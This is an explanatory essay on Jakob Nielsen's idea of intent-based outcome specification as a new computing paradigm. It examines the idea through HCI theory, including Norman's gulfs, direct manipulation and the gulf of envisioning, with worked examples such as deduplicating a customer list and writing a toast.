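# Telling computers what you want instead of how to do it: intent-based outcome specification

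## The claim and what it means

Intent-based outcome specification is a way of using a computer in which a person describes the result they want and the system decides how to produce it. People do this when they ask ChatGPT for a polite letter to a landlord, or tell an AI agent (an AI system that plans and takes actions on a user's behalf, such as editing files or sending messages) to arrange a hotel stay. The phrase comes from the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen. In *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years* (2023), he argued that generative AI, software that produces text or images from a written request, was bringing only the third basic way of operating computers since about 1945. "UI" stands for user interface, the part of a system through which people give it instructions and see what it has done.

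### Three periods

Nielsen's history starts with batch processing. The user worked out the whole job in advance, often as a deck of punched cards, and handed it in at a data centre. The machine ran the job later, frequently overnight, with no further input from the user, who collected a thick printout the next morning. One mistake in the deck could produce no output or nonsense, and people commonly needed several days to get a job right.

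Command-based interaction began around 1964 with time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once. The user gives one instruction at a time and can look at the result before giving the next. Nielsen stresses the importance of seeing each result because it lets users reassess and change their approach after every command, so they do not need a finished goal at the start.

He counts three generations of technology as this one paradigm: command lines such as Unix and DOS, the full-screen text terminals of IBM mainframes, and the graphical interfaces of the Macintosh, Windows and every current smartphone. Tapping an icon on a phone is as much a command as typing a program's name at a Unix prompt, and in both cases the person has to know which step comes next. The generations differ in how much they show. Unix printed nothing when a command succeeded, so people had to guess the machine's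 new state, while a well-designed graphical interface displays that state after every click.

In 2023, Nielsen saw that users could now get a result without specifying the steps. His example is a request for a drawing for the cover of a pulp science-fiction magazine, showing a cowboy in a space suit on an airless world with two red moons. An illustrator using the 2021 version of Photoshop would have issued hundreds of commands to make that picture. Microsoft's Bing Image Creator gave Nielsen four candidates in a few seconds from one sentence.

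The ways of working in this history differ in who works out the steps and how often the user can see the result. A batch user worked out every step and saw the result once, at the end. A Photoshop user also works out every step, but sees the result after each one. When Nielsen ordered the cover, he worked out none of the steps and saw the result once. The new way of working resembles batch processing in how rarely the user sees the result, and more so as AI runs lengthen from seconds to hours.

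### The reversed locus of control

Nielsen writes that the new paradigm "completely reverses the locus of control", meaning who chooses the next step. In Photoshop, the illustrator chooses each step, such as which layer and brush to use or whether to make the left-hand moon a darker red. The program carries out each command exactly, which is useful, but people often issue commands that do something other than what they meant. When the illustrator requests the cover in a sentence, the system makes most of the choices. The sentence specifies a handful of things and leaves the system to settle the rest, including the cowboy's pose, the direction of the light and the cut of the suit. This is called underspecification.

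"Completely" is too strong, because the person who orders the cover still sets the goal, accepts or rejects the picture, and can ask again. Nielsen partly concedes this in the same article. He doubts that "interaction" is the right word for an exchange with no turn-taking, but then says that he dislikes the space suits and that another round with the AI might fix them. He complains that the tools of 2023 supported such rounds badly.

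*Interactive AI Alignment* (2023), which took up Nielsen's term later that year, divides the cycle into three steps: the user communicates a desired outcome, the AI interprets it and performs the operations, and the user receives the output. User and system can agree or fail to agree on what the system should do and, separately, on how it should do it. The paper calls agreement on how "process alignment", which means giving the user some control over the system's process and some view into it. If this is possible, users can hand over a goal without handing over every step, and how much control they lose depends partly on design.

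### Nielsen's own reservations

Four days after the first article, Nielsen published *The Articulation Barrier* (2023), about the difficulty of putting wishes into prose. A graphical interface shows people what they can do, but a blank text box makes them write out what they want, which he considers harder than reading. He compares it to a department head giving the IT staff a specification for new software. He thinks the finished program has almost no chance of doing what the department needs, because people cannot state their needs accurately in a document. He also took the new job of "prompt engineer", a specialist in wording requests to AI, as a sign that ordinary professionals were struggling.

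Nielsen had found no large international study of writing, so he used reading tests that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, ran between 2012 and 2017 on a little under a quarter of a million people. In most rich countries, about half of adults scored below the level at which a reader can draw meaning from longer stretches of text. He concluded that half the population could not write well enough to use ChatGPT well, and offered what he called a guess that only about 10% could make advanced use of it. The first figure relies on reading scores to estimate writing ability, and neither figure comes from watching people use an AI system.

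In *Predicting the AI Interface 30 Years Ago* (2026), which assesses his own forecasts from the 1990s, Nielsen says that the interface that won has no learning curve because everybody already speaks its language. He also repeats that about half of adults in rich countries struggle to say in prose what they want. Both can be true, because almost anyone can get something out of a chatbot, and people who write well may still get more. In *Aided Prompt Understanding*, he says that people once had difficulty knowing the commands and now have difficulty expressing what they want.

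His other reservation in 2023 was that AI systems were prone to putting false information in their results, and that users who do not know how a result was produced find it harder to correct. For example, an illustrator who painted a moon too large knows which layer it is on, but someone who asked an AI for the picture has to describe the fault and hope that the next version changes nothing else.

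For these reasons, Nielsen did not expect clicking to disappear. He called himself a "GUI bigot" (a GUI is a graphical user interface) and predicted hybrid interfaces that combine stated outcomes with buttons and menus. He pointed, without much enthusiasm, to an early example in the AI feature of the writing assistant Grammarly, where people could type a request or click a button for a few common ones.

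### Why a prompt is still a kind of order

Nielsen had predicted a larger break thirty years earlier. In *Noncommand User Interfaces* (1993) he described systems that would watch people and infer what they needed, without waiting for a command. One example was a video game in which an eye tracker kept the paddle under whatever point the player was looking at, so the paddle followed the ball as a side effect of the player watching it. Dragging a file to the trash can did not qualify, however natural it felt, because the user moves the icon to give the computer an instruction.

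The 2023 article uses a car door to place the new paradigm between the old commands and the more radical idea of noncommand systems. Turning a key in the lock is an explicit command. Saying "I want the car to be unlocked" to a car with voice recognition specifies an outcome. A car that unlocks when its owner pulls the handle is a noncommand system, because the owner would have pulled the handle anyway. Nielsen wrote then that generative AI did not reach the noncommand level, because the user still has to state an intent.

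By 2026 Nielsen had loosened this usage. When he graded his old forecasts, he gave a perfect score to the prediction that computers would interpret users instead of obeying them literally, since much of a language model's value lies in filling the gaps in a prompt. He dated the arrival of noncommand interfaces to 2023. The stricter usage is more helpful because a person who types a prompt has a written request to compare with the result, whereas the owner pulling the car handle has made no request that anyone could compare with what the car did.

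### The 2026 restatement

In *Intent by Discovery* (March 2026), Nielsen writes that a usable intent contains a desired outcome, constraints on acceptable behaviour, and a "delegation boundary" that defines what the system may do. "Plan my Chicago trip" supplies only the outcome. The system also needs to know the budget, which meetings cannot move, and whether it may buy tickets or should only prepare options. An image generator in 2023 hardly needed a delegation boundary because a mistake would only produce a bad picture, but a system that can spend money needs one.

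Delegation, in this sense, means giving a system both a task and the choice of how to do it. A washing machine does the washing, but its owner picks the programme and so delegates little. Someone who asks a cleaner to get a stain out of a jacket delegates the whole job, because the cleaner chooses the method. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) add that delegation also assigns authority and responsibility, and so raises the question of who answers for the outcome.

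The user becomes a supervisor instead of an operator. Nielsen likens this to managing a chauffeur instead of driving the car. Carrying out the task takes little effort, and judging whether the result matches the goal becomes the bottleneck. He also wants the system to show how it has interpreted the user's intent and what it plans to do next. Afterwards, he wants it to report what it changed and what the user can still undo, since a person who did not perform the steps cannot remember them.

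Two further articles that year complicate the idea of "specification". In May Nielsen, in *Design Changing from Artifact-Production to Intent-Shaping*, called a prompt only a rough first attempt to state an intent. The real intent also includes unmentioned trade-offs, the person's tolerance for risk, and the failures they would find unacceptable. In June Nielsen, in *Intentmaking, Sensemaking, and AI Boundary Objects*, argued from research at Google DeepMind that people doing advanced work with AI discover their goals by experimenting. If so, users often have no finished goal for the system to carry out, and the first result partly serves to help them find out what they want. Current tools give people little help with this. According to *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a taxonomy of systems for people and AI to create things together, existing systems can infer what a user wants from behaviour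 but rarely show the inference in a lasting form that the user can inspect and revise. Users end up repeatedly correcting the output when the error is in what the system inferred about them.

### Control, predictability and verifiability

Control is the user's power to decide, change, stop or undo the steps that produce a result. A taxi passenger can name the address, object to the route and get out, but has less control than the driver, who decides which way to go at every junction. Some steps cannot be undone. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending one, and argue that irreversible actions, such as making a financial trade or deleting a database, need stricter safeguards.

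Predictability is how well a user can tell in advance what the system will do with a given request. A passenger who presses 4 in a lift knows it will go to the fourth floor, but a customer who asks a new barber for "a bit shorter" can't be sure of the result. Computer scientists were arguing about predictability long before chatbots. In *Beyond Intelligent Machines*, Shneiderman (1993) wanted designers to drop the ideal of the intelligent machine in favour of interfaces that people could predict and control. With generative AI, the same prompt can produce a different answer on each run, a difficulty Nielsen admits he did not foresee in the 1990s.

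Verifiability is how easily and reliably a user can check that the result is what they wanted. Anyone can check a new light bulb by flicking the switch, but few people can tell by looking whether a garage changed their brake fluid. Tomašev and colleagues place mathematical proofs and formally verified code at the easy end, where a delegator can check the work without trusting whoever did it. They place open-ended research at the hard end, where the delegator must choose between trust and expensive oversight.

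The magazine cover is a favorable example for Nielsen's claim because, as with the light bulb, the result is easy to judge. He could not have predicted the space suits, but he saw at once that he disliked them, and he lost nothing by discarding the picture. A summary of medical research with one invented finding looks just like an accurate summary. The person who requests it gives up the same control as the person who requests a cover, but could lose far more as a result.

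### New, and a replacement

Nielsen claims that stating outcomes is a new way of operating computers, and that it takes over from the old way. These two claims need different evidence.

How new the paradigm is depends partly on how one counts earlier ones. A table in Nielsen's 1993 paper lists command languages, full-screen menus and windowed interfaces as separate paradigms, while his 2023 article groups them as one. But the text of the 1993 paper already treats the precise command as the principle underlying every earlier interface. A passage he wrote in October 2005 is harder to reconcile with the claim of newness. Reviewing the coming version of Microsoft Office, which let people pick a finished look from a gallery instead of applying formatting step by step, he announced a "results-oriented" interface as a new paradigm. In the passage, which is reproduced in the blog post Microsoft's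 *Next Generation UI* (2005), he praises a design that lets users "specify the results they want", very close to his 2023 wording. The Office gallery offered a fixed set of results, whereas users can ask for anything in a prompt. So the novelty may lie more in the range of goals a system accepts than in the idea of accepting goals.

Nielsen's position on whether intent-based outcome specification will replace the old paradigm has varied. In 2023 Nielsen expected the old paradigm to survive in a less dominant role. In May 2025 Nielsen suggested that AI might mean the end of interface design in the traditional sense. In *Intent by Discovery*, the graphical interface is "demoted" but remains as the place where people inspect and correct work that the AI has done elsewhere. In 2026 the IEEE Computer Society, a professional body for computing, made the stronger claim that agents are becoming the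 primary way people interact with systems.

Forecasts of this kind, including Nielsen's, have a poor record on timing. In a 1993 table, he predicted that noncommand interfaces would reach "everybody" in a generation beginning in 1996. He concedes in his self-assessment that the web and then the touchscreen arrived instead, and that users kept pointing at things on screens for another 27 years.

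## Theory: the gulfs of execution and evaluation

Getting a computer to do something takes effort, and so does finding out what it did. Nielsen's claim is mostly about the first kind of effort, but an older theory covers both. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) tries to explain why people took so readily to the graphical programs of the time, and why the same programs could become tedious. Its explanation depends on how far a person's thoughts are from what the machine accepts and displays.

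Shneiderman had named this kind of program direct manipulation. In his definition, the screen always shows the object the user cares about. The user acts on it by moving it or pressing a labelled button, instead of typing commands in a complex syntax. Every operation is quick, small and reversible, and the user sees its effect at once.

Dragging a photo into a folder comes close to the ideal of direct manipulation, but most clicking does not. *Instrumental Interaction* (Beaudouin-Lafon and Mackay, 2024) describes resizing text in a typical editor, where the user clicks the text, looks for a command in the toolbar, types a number into a dialog box and presses OK. Only the first of these actions is performed on the text itself. Ordinary software therefore reaches the ideal for some actions but not others, and comparing prompts with the ideal makes the software they would replace look better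 than it is.

### Seven stages and two gulfs

Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, divides the use of any device into seven stages. Someone whose bath is too cold has a goal (a warm bath), forms an intention (make the water hotter), specifies an action (open the hot tap half a turn) and executes it. They then perceive the state of the system (the water on their hand), interpret it (hotter than before) and evaluate it against the goal (still not warm enough). Norman regards the stages as an approximation, since people skip them, repeat them and take them out of order.

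He also uses a bath to show what goes wrong. An old bath has separate hot and cold taps, each with its own spout. The bather cares about the temperature and the total flow, but the taps control the flows of hot and cold water. To make the water hotter without changing the total flow, the bather has to turn both taps at once. This is the gulf of execution, the distance between what a user wants and the actions the system accepts. The two spouts also make it hard to tell how hot the combined water is. This is the gulf of evaluation, the distance between what the system shows and what the user must know to judge whether they have reached the goal.

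Separate inventions dealt with the two problems. A spout that mixed the water let bathers feel the result, but they still had to adjust two taps. The single lever, which came later, let them set the temperature directly. A designer can therefore narrow one gulf without narrowing the other.

In another of Norman's examples, a writer prints a draft letter, dislikes the look of it and forms the intention to improve its appearance. The word processor has no such command. The writer therefore decides to replace indented paragraphs with block paragraphs, works out that this means changing every ".pp" in the source file to ".sp", and edits the file. Checking whether the change worked requires another intention, to format the file and print it again. Today the writer could type the original intention as a prompt and skip the other steps. But choosing block paragraphs was also a decision about what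 "improve" meant, and a writer who types only the prompt leaves that decision to the system.

Delay makes evaluation harder. Norman owned a refrigerator with two controls, one labelled for the freezer and one for fresh food. Each control affected both compartments, and the instructions told him to wait 24 hours after any change. By the time he could judge the result, he no longer remembered what he had done. An AI agent that works for several hours creates a similar problem, because its user may have forgotten the details of what they wanted when there is finally something to check.

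### Semantic and articulatory distance

Hutchins and colleagues treat every interface as a language, even one made of switches or a steering wheel. They describe two kinds of distance between users and this language. The first, semantic distance, is the gap between what the user wants to say and the meaning of what the language lets them say. It is large when the language cannot express what the user wants, or can do so only in a long, roundabout way. Their extreme case is a machine that can do anything but accepts only the most elementary operations, which makes every interesting task difficult.

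Articulatory distance is the gap between an expression's meaning and its physical form. It is small when a user moves a mouse left to move the cursor left, because the gesture resembles its effect. It is larger when a Unix user types "cat" to display a file, because nothing about the word suggests displaying anything. Nielsen's articulation barrier involves both semantic and articulatory distance. A department head may not know exactly what the new software should do, which is a semantic problem, or may know but write badly, which is an articulatory one.

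Both distances also occur in the machine's output to the user. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with a water tank from Steamer, a program that taught students how a ship's steam plant works. An operator wants to control how fast the water is rising. If a gauge shows only the current level, the operator has to watch it, remember earlier readings and calculate the rate. A rise from 40 to 46 centimetres in three minutes, for example, is 2 centimetres a minute. A second display shows the rate directly. The first gauge gives the operator all the necessary information, but the operator has to translate it into the terms of the goal.

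Designers can shorten the distance by moving the language towards the user, as the second tank display does, or users can shorten it by learning to think in the language's terms. Hutchins and colleagues warn that some intentions may never occur to users who adapt in this way.

In the heading "Automated Behavior Does Not Reduce Semantic Distance", Hutchins and colleagues use "automated" to describe people's practised habits, not work done by machines. Their example is an expert in the text editor vi who thinks "delete that word" while their fingers type "dw", and who cannot imagine anything more direct. Hutchins and colleagues reply that the gulf is as wide as ever, but the expert has learned to cross it without noticing and so credits the editor with their own work.

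The same caution applies to chatbots. Someone who has spent a year learning which phrases get good results may feel that the system understands what they want, when those results are due in good part to their own skill.

### A conversation or a world

Distance explains how hard an interface is to use, but Hutchins and colleagues thought it missed the feeling of handling objects directly, which was what people liked about the new programs. They explained that feeling by contrasting two metaphors for an interface. In the conversation metaphor, the user and the system exchange statements about a world that the interface does not show. In the model-world metaphor, the interface shows the objects, and they change when the user acts on them.

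Their example is a list of files. On most systems of the time, a user who asked for a listing got back a set of names. The names were only text, so acting on one did nothing to the file. In a model world, the listing would put the files themselves in front of the user, ready for the next operation. This works only if the user can use what the system displays as part of the next instruction. In conversation, people can refer back to an earlier remark, but "one cannot operate upon what has been said". Words on a screen can work as well as pictures if they behave like the things they name.

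The choice of metaphor also affects how people regard the machine. In *Direct manipulation*, Johnson and Roberts looked back on the Xerox Star, an early commercial workstation with windows and icons, and called natural-language interfaces "inherently indirect". They thought such interfaces encouraged people to see the computer as an assistant or co-worker, while direct manipulation encouraged them to see it as a tool.

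In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan (1998) thought this contrast mattered less than it seemed. People in conversation constantly look for evidence that the other person has understood, and Brennan argued that computer interfaces fail when they don't provide this evidence. In one of her examples, a man called Don wants to put two files in a directory named "public". He types a command to copy each file there, and each time the system returns only a prompt. Later he finds that he had never created the directory, so the system had saved the first file under the name "public" and then overwritten it with the second. Both commands were legal, so no error message appeared.

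Don could have stopped in time if the system had named the file it was about to overwrite. Brennan proposed that a system should give more feedback when a misunderstanding would do more harm. For instance, a telephone system that mistakes "read email messages" for "delete email messages" should ask before acting. In her view, direct manipulation succeeds because it routinely gives this feedback by showing the effect of each small step.

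Her argument is encouraging for intent-based systems, because a system that takes written requests can show how it has interpreted them. The two metaphors still differ, however. A better reply would have told Don what was about to happen to his file, but he would have had to answer with another command.

### The map of interfaces

Hutchins, Hollan and Norman map interfaces by distance and engagement, their term for the feeling of acting on the objects themselves, and mark four reference points on the map.

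| | Interface as conversation | Interface as model world |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the user's goals | Low-level language | Low-level world |
| Close to the user's goals | High-level language | Direct manipulation |

A programmer who writes instructions for individual memory cells is using a low-level language, while an analyst who types one command to run a standard statistical test is using a high-level one. A world of objects on a screen can also be low-level, as in a drawing program where the only way to make a bar chart is to place each rectangle by hand. The user is handling real objects, but at the wrong level. Hutchins and colleagues thought some of the new graphical programs were like this, attractive at first but clumsy once people knew what they wanted to do. As an example of direct manipulation, they imagined a statistics program in which the user draws a line from a column of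 data to a graph, circles a cluster of points and treats them as a new data set.

Ballas, Heitmeyer and Pérez (1992) of the US Naval Research Laboratory later built four interfaces, one for each corner of the map, for *Evaluating Two Aspects of Direct Manipulation in Advanced Cockpits*. They asked 20 people to follow a moving target with a joystick while marking other aircraft and missile sites as hostile or neutral. The computer took over the marking whenever the joystick task became difficult, and the person had to resume it when the joystick task eased. Some participants saw the marking task as a moving picture like a radar screen, and others saw it as a table of figures, which the researchers considered further from how a pilot thinks. Within each group, some answered by touching the objects on the screen and others by pressing keys.

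The researchers compared how quickly each person made their first and seventh decisions after taking over from the computer. People with both the picture and the touchscreen, the direct manipulation condition, were as fast on the first decision as on the seventh. Those with only one of these started slowly but caught up by the seventh. Those with the table and the keys were slow on both decisions. People who had the picture also reported being more aware of the situation when the computer handed the task back, although they had not been doing the task themselves.

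This is modest support for the theory. Only five people used each interface, and the four groups did not differ significantly in speed or accuracy over the whole session. The table was better for simple decisions, and reaching for the touchscreen disturbed people's aim with the joystick. Ballas and colleagues also found distance and engagement difficult to define and separate. The result is still relevant to delegation because it concerns a person resuming a job after a machine has done part of it. The people who resumed best had displays that let them follow the situation in the meantime.

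### What closeness costs

Hutchins and colleagues did not think that every interface should move to the direct manipulation corner. A language that matches one kind of task makes that task easy but is less general, and in the extreme case "outside that specialized domain, nothing can be done". Norman compares such tools to an apple peeler. Some systems tried to be both easy and general by letting people add specialised commands to a general core. Hutchins and colleagues cite the programming language Lisp and the Unix operating system, which grew so large that even experts did not know everything in them.

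Direct manipulation also has drawbacks. It handles repetition badly. Someone renaming 500 photos is better off describing the operation once in a script than performing it 500 times. It handles abstraction badly because an icon stands for one particular thing and can't easily stand for "any file of this kind". It also makes precision depend on the user's hand. Cohen (1992), in *The Role Of Natural Language In A Multimodal Interface*, added that it gives little help with objects not on the screen, relations in time and large sets of things.

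Cohen noted that these are the strengths of language. "Every customer who has not ordered since March" is a short phrase, but there is no obvious way to point at that group of customers. Desain (1988) compared natural language with direct manipulation in *Direct manipulation and the design of user interfaces* and likewise concluded that the two complement each other in many respects. Graphical programs have not solved the problem since. In 2024 Beaudouin-Lafon and Mackay still listed repetition and abstraction among the weaknesses of direct manipulation.

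Hutchins and colleagues add that a direct interface is not necessarily an easy one. If the interface disappears, users still face the difficulty of the task itself. Someone who does not understand statistics will struggle with the statistics program that Hutchins and colleagues imagine, however well it is designed.

### Where a stated goal belongs on the map

Intent-based outcome specification is a high-level, conversational kind of interface. It comes closer to the user's goals than the high-level languages of 1985 did, because users can now just type "improve the appearance of the letter."

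Natural-language requests also seem to avoid the loss of generality. Hutchins and colleagues expected that a language both general and close to every task would need a huge vocabulary, because human intentions vary so much. English already has that vocabulary, including words for tax returns, sonnets and steam plants, and people knew those words before they used a computer.

Requests that state an intent lack the fixed meaning of commands. A command in a statistics program does one thing, which its designer settled in advance and described in the manual, so the user can learn what to expect. "Remove the duplicates" has no settled definition, so the system has to interpret it when the request arrives, and may interpret it differently tomorrow. Some later writers count the difficulty of foreseeing the system's interpretation as a separate "gulf of envisioning", which *Reflections and New Directions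 for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) places beside Norman's two gulfs.

The limits of the language have also become harder to see. Someone who wants a specialised program to do something outside its field finds no command for it, but a chatbot asked for something it does badly will usually give a result anyway, and the result may look good.

In 1986, Norman described enjoying a program for building pinball games out of parts on the screen. His games were terrible, and he wished for a tool that would do what he intended instead of what he did. But he worried that an intelligent system could leave the user as a passive observer, with no control over which operations take place or how. To address this, he proposed that tools make their operations and assumptions visible.

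The map also handles stated goals poorly because it has one axis for distance, while users have two gulfs to cross. This hardly matters for direct manipulation, where users act on the same object that shows the effect, so a user who drags a file sees where it went. With a stated goal, the gulf of execution can be narrow while the gulf of evaluation is wide. The request may be one sentence in the user's own words, and the reply may be "Done" or a set of changes to 40 files. Outcome specification therefore needs two marks on the map, one for the request and one for the result, and the position of the second depends on what the system displays.

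Like the old list of file names, a chat reply such as "I removed 24 entries" describes the entries. The user can refer to the reply in another request but cannot pick up an entry and put it back. Many AI systems now work inside documents and spreadsheets, where the user can click on the result and edit it, which restores some of the missing engagement. The user can click on a cell that the system filled in wrongly, but not on a row that it deleted.

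### A list of 400 customers

Suppose a shop has a customer list with 400 entries, in which 30 pairs of entries share a name. In 24 of the pairs, both entries are for the same person. The other six pairs are different people with the same name. There are no other duplicates, so the correct list has 376 entries.

A shopkeeper who does the job by hand sorts the list by name and compares the addresses and telephone numbers in each pair. They make 30 decisions, see the effect of each one, and can undo any of them. If the fifth pair is a customer who moved house, the shopkeeper knows to watch for others who have moved. But the work is dull, and direct manipulation supports such repetitive tasks badly. Few people would want to do it for 3,000 pairs.

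Now the shopkeeper types "remove the duplicates". The system has to decide what a duplicate is. Suppose it chooses two entries with the same name and address. It correctly deletes 22 duplicates, but it also deletes the entries of two real customers, sons who share their fathers' names and addresses. It misses two duplicates because those customers moved between their first and second entries. In total, it deletes 24 entries and leaves 376.

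The list has 376 entries, as the shopkeeper expected from the shop's accounts, but it contains four errors. Two customers are missing and two others are listed twice, so the list includes only 374 different people. If a system wrongly deletes *d* customers and misses *m* duplicates, the list ends up with 376 − *d* + *m* entries, so the total depends only on the difference between the two kinds of error. A run with six wrong deletions and six missed duplicates would also leave 376 entries.

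What the shopkeeper can find out depends on what the system shows.

| What the system shows | Decisions the user can check | Errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The total only | 0 | 0 of 4 |
| The 24 deletions, each beside the entry it matched | 24 | 2 of 4 |
| All 30 decisions, with both entries in each pair | 30 | 4 of 4 |

The list of deletions shows the two missing sons but not the two missed duplicates, because the system did nothing to them. Only a list that includes the pairs the system left alone shows all four errors, and even then the shopkeeper has to look closely enough to notice them.

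A determined shopkeeper who gets only the total is a little like the operator watching the water gauge. The finished list still contains six pairs with the same name, and checking them will reveal the two missed duplicates. But nothing in the list shows that the sons were removed. To find them, the shopkeeper has to compare it with the original and work out which 24 entries are gone.

Checking the full list of decisions still takes 30 judgments, as many as doing the job by hand, so the shopkeeper saves only the searching and deleting. They can reduce the judging by checking only a sample. A random sample of ten has about an 82% chance of including at least one of the four errors, so it will probably show that something is wrong, but it usually won't include all four. If the system shows only the total, the shopkeeper can't check even a sample.

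A list of thirty bare names would not be enough, because the shopkeeper needs the addresses and telephone numbers to judge a pair. If each line also had a button to reverse the decision, the shopkeeper could act directly on the system's output, as in a model world. Without the button, they would have to write another request, such as "put back the younger Mr Hughes", and then check the result.

People who use AI in spreadsheets run into the same difficulties. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched eight people work out the cost of restocking a food warehouse with an agent that paused after each step, explained it and highlighted the cells it had changed. Three had trouble turning their goals into concrete instructions, and tended to start with broad requests that left important decisions to the agent. Four said the highlighted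 values did not show them how the agent had calculated them. Five hesitated to correct a step because they could not tell what the correction would change later on. The group was small and young, and half were computer scientists, so other people may well find it harder.

For both the customer list and the spreadsheet, the theory predicts that a user who states a goal will spend less effort on asking and more on checking. The amount of extra checking depends on the system's display and the kind of result. It is almost nothing for a picture the user can judge at a glance, but for a list with hidden deletions it can approach the effort of redoing the whole job. The theory does not quantify these differences. Hutchins and colleagues wrote that they knew of no way to measure how much of one kind of effort was worth accepting to reduce another.

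## Theory: what changes when the user supplies only the goal

The shopkeeper with the customer list knew their customers, so they could spot the system's errors once it displayed all its decisions. People often ask AI systems for things they have thought about much less. Someone who needs a toast for a friend's retirement party may not know what it should contain until they try to write it. The theory of the two gulfs is of little help here, because both gulfs are distances from an intention that already exists.

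*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2024) traces the omission to how researchers have used Norman's seven stages. Most interface research takes the second stage, forming the intention, as given. Someone who studies the "Bold" button has no reason to ask why a writer wanted bold type, since the button does the same thing whatever the reason. A language model works from the user's account of what they want, so a vague intention gives it little to work from.

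### Three changes at once

Subramonyam and colleagues compare a calculator with ChatGPT on three dimensions. Functional flexibility is the range of tasks a system can perform. A calculator has only the functions its designers gave it, while a chatbot can rewrite appliance installation instructions for a five-year-old although nobody built a function for that. Intent specificity is how precisely users state what they want. A calculator needs a complete calculation, while a chatbot accepts either "Write a toast for Taylor" or a request for a five-minute toast that mentions golf and has a humorous twist. Output determinacy is how fully the input determines the output. A calculator always gives 56 for 7 × 8, but a chatbot can return a different toast each time for the same request.

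The three changes make it harder to learn from mistakes. Someone who presses the wrong key on a calculator can find out which key caused the wrong answer. If a system writes a dull toast, it might be bad at writing toasts, the request might have been too vague, or this run might have turned out badly, and the user can't tell which from one result.

Subramonyam and colleagues agree that stating a goal narrows the gulf of execution and may widen the gulf of evaluation. They add a third, the gulf of envisioning, which is the distance between a person's first intention and a prompt that foresees what the system can do with it. It has three parts:

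- The capability gap is not knowing how the task should go in enough detail to ask for it. A person who cuts two pages to one makes dozens of choices about what to keep, and a user who wants a good summary has to know which of those choices to mention. Experience does not always help. People who make peanut butter sandwiches without thinking may leave out steps when they write the instructions, because it is the making that reminds them.
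- The instruction gap is knowing what you want and failing to word it so that the system produces it. Small changes of wording can change the output a great deal, and experienced users learn what a word like "punchy" tends to do. Better models can shrink this gap by coping with more ways of saying the same thing.
- The intentionality gap opens when the result arrives. Subramonyam and colleagues first describe it as not knowing what to expect from the output, and later as having no internal benchmark to judge it by. The two descriptions fit together, since someone who expected nothing in particular has nothing to compare the result with.

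### The missing yardstick

Someone who writes the toast by hand might remember four stories about Taylor and drop one because it would embarrass Taylor's family. They might try a joke at the end, find that it falls flat, and move it to the beginning. When they finish, they have a standard for judging the draft, because they know which stories they could have told and why they left one out.

A person who types "Write a toast for Taylor" goes straight from the goal to judging the text, without first learning what a good toast for Taylor looks like by remembering stories and rejecting some of them. The text may be fluent and warm but lack the best story, and the user won't miss it because they never recalled it. Subramonyam and colleagues say that such users will struggle to tell whether the system can do better, and how.

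They expect two consequences. Users may rely too heavily on the system and stop comparing its output with their own goals. They may also fixate on the first version. Earlier research on problem solving found that people who have seen one solution tend to stay close to it, so a user may keep revising a mediocre toast when a different one would have been much better. Asking for another round, the usual remedy for a poor first answer, does little to prevent this.

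Subramonyam and colleagues drew these ideas from cognitive psychology and their own analysis of existing tools, and did not run an experiment. In one study they cite, artists who spent longer handling and rearranging objects for a still-life drawing produced work that experts rated as more original, and had more professional success years later. That fits the theory, but artists who like to explore may simply be better artists.

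The user could instead think the toast through first and put the results in the prompt, but this is often not worth the effort. It is sensible for someone who only needs an adequate toast to just ask for one. *Towards Intent-based User Interfaces* (Ding, 2024) reports an experiment in which 40 people produced news headlines under several arrangements and 20 experts rated the results. The headlines that an early GPT-3 model wrote from a single request were good on average. A news article already contains what its headline should convey, so the user has little to envision.

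Ding found something different in a harder task, in which ten data analysts explored a data set by asking for charts. The experienced analysts wrote requests like commands, naming the variables and colours to use, and got good charts. The novices asked questions such as "Can you tell me the trend?" and got worse ones. With ten people and only early findings, this is weak evidence, but it fits the capability gap, because the people who could have done the analysis themselves were better at asking for it. The experts' precision also had a drawback, as they kept refining the same charts and explored fewer alternatives.

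### The "how" that the user hands over

Subramonyam and colleagues look at what goes on in the user's head, while *Interactive AI Alignment*, by Michael Terry and colleagues, looks at what the user and the system have to agree on. ("Alignment" here means getting an AI system to do what a person intends.) In their running example, a user types "Write a TODO app", meaning a program for keeping a list of tasks, which leaves open the programming language, the device and every feature. The paper distinguishes three kinds of agreement, each with a gulf that the user has to cross.

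| Agreement on | How a coding assistant could support it | The gulf |
|---|---|---|
| What to produce (specification alignment) | It says it will write a web app in which users can add and delete items | Specification gulf |
| How to produce it (process alignment) | It says which ready-made code libraries and which coding style it will use | Process gulf |
| Whether the result is right (evaluation alignment) | It runs the app in a sealed test environment and adds comments to the code | Validation gulf |

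The user and the assistant need not settle everything before the assistant starts work, and Terry and colleagues warn that doing so would be impractical. Both may save time if the assistant writes the app at once and the user then corrects it. But Terry and colleagues say the user should confirm the assistant's interpretation before it takes any action that is costly, affects safety or cannot be undone.

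The process gulf covers the part of the work that Nielsen's user no longer does. It arises because the system reaches the result by a different route from a person and represents things differently along the way. Many image generators start from random visual noise and gradually turn it into a picture. They can't follow a painter's instruction to "do the background first" because there is no stage at which only the background exists. PromptPaint, a research program, lets users swap one prompt for another partway through this process. This gives them control over the process, though its stages differ from a painter's.

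Terry and colleagues suggest giving users a "surrogate process", a simpler version of the computer's steps that they can read and change. They cite a spreadsheet tool that writes code from a request and translates the code into plain-language steps. When the user edits the steps, the tool writes new code from them. People who tried it found that the steps helped them understand the code and find faults. The steps match what the code does because the tool produces them from the code by fixed rules. A language model's explanation of its own choices may not be accurate, because it isn't produced this way.

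A hidden process also makes faults harder to correct, as Nielsen warned. *Bridging Gulfs in UI Generation through Semantic Guidance* (2026) gives the example of a designer who asks for a "professional dashboard" and gets one with a dark theme. The system may have taken "professional" to mean dark, it may have followed a common pattern for dashboards, or the choice may have been arbitrary. The designer should change the word if it caused the dark theme, but if the choice was arbitrary, the same prompt may produce a light theme next time. The finished screen looks the same in every case, so the designer has to do what the paper calls "detective work".

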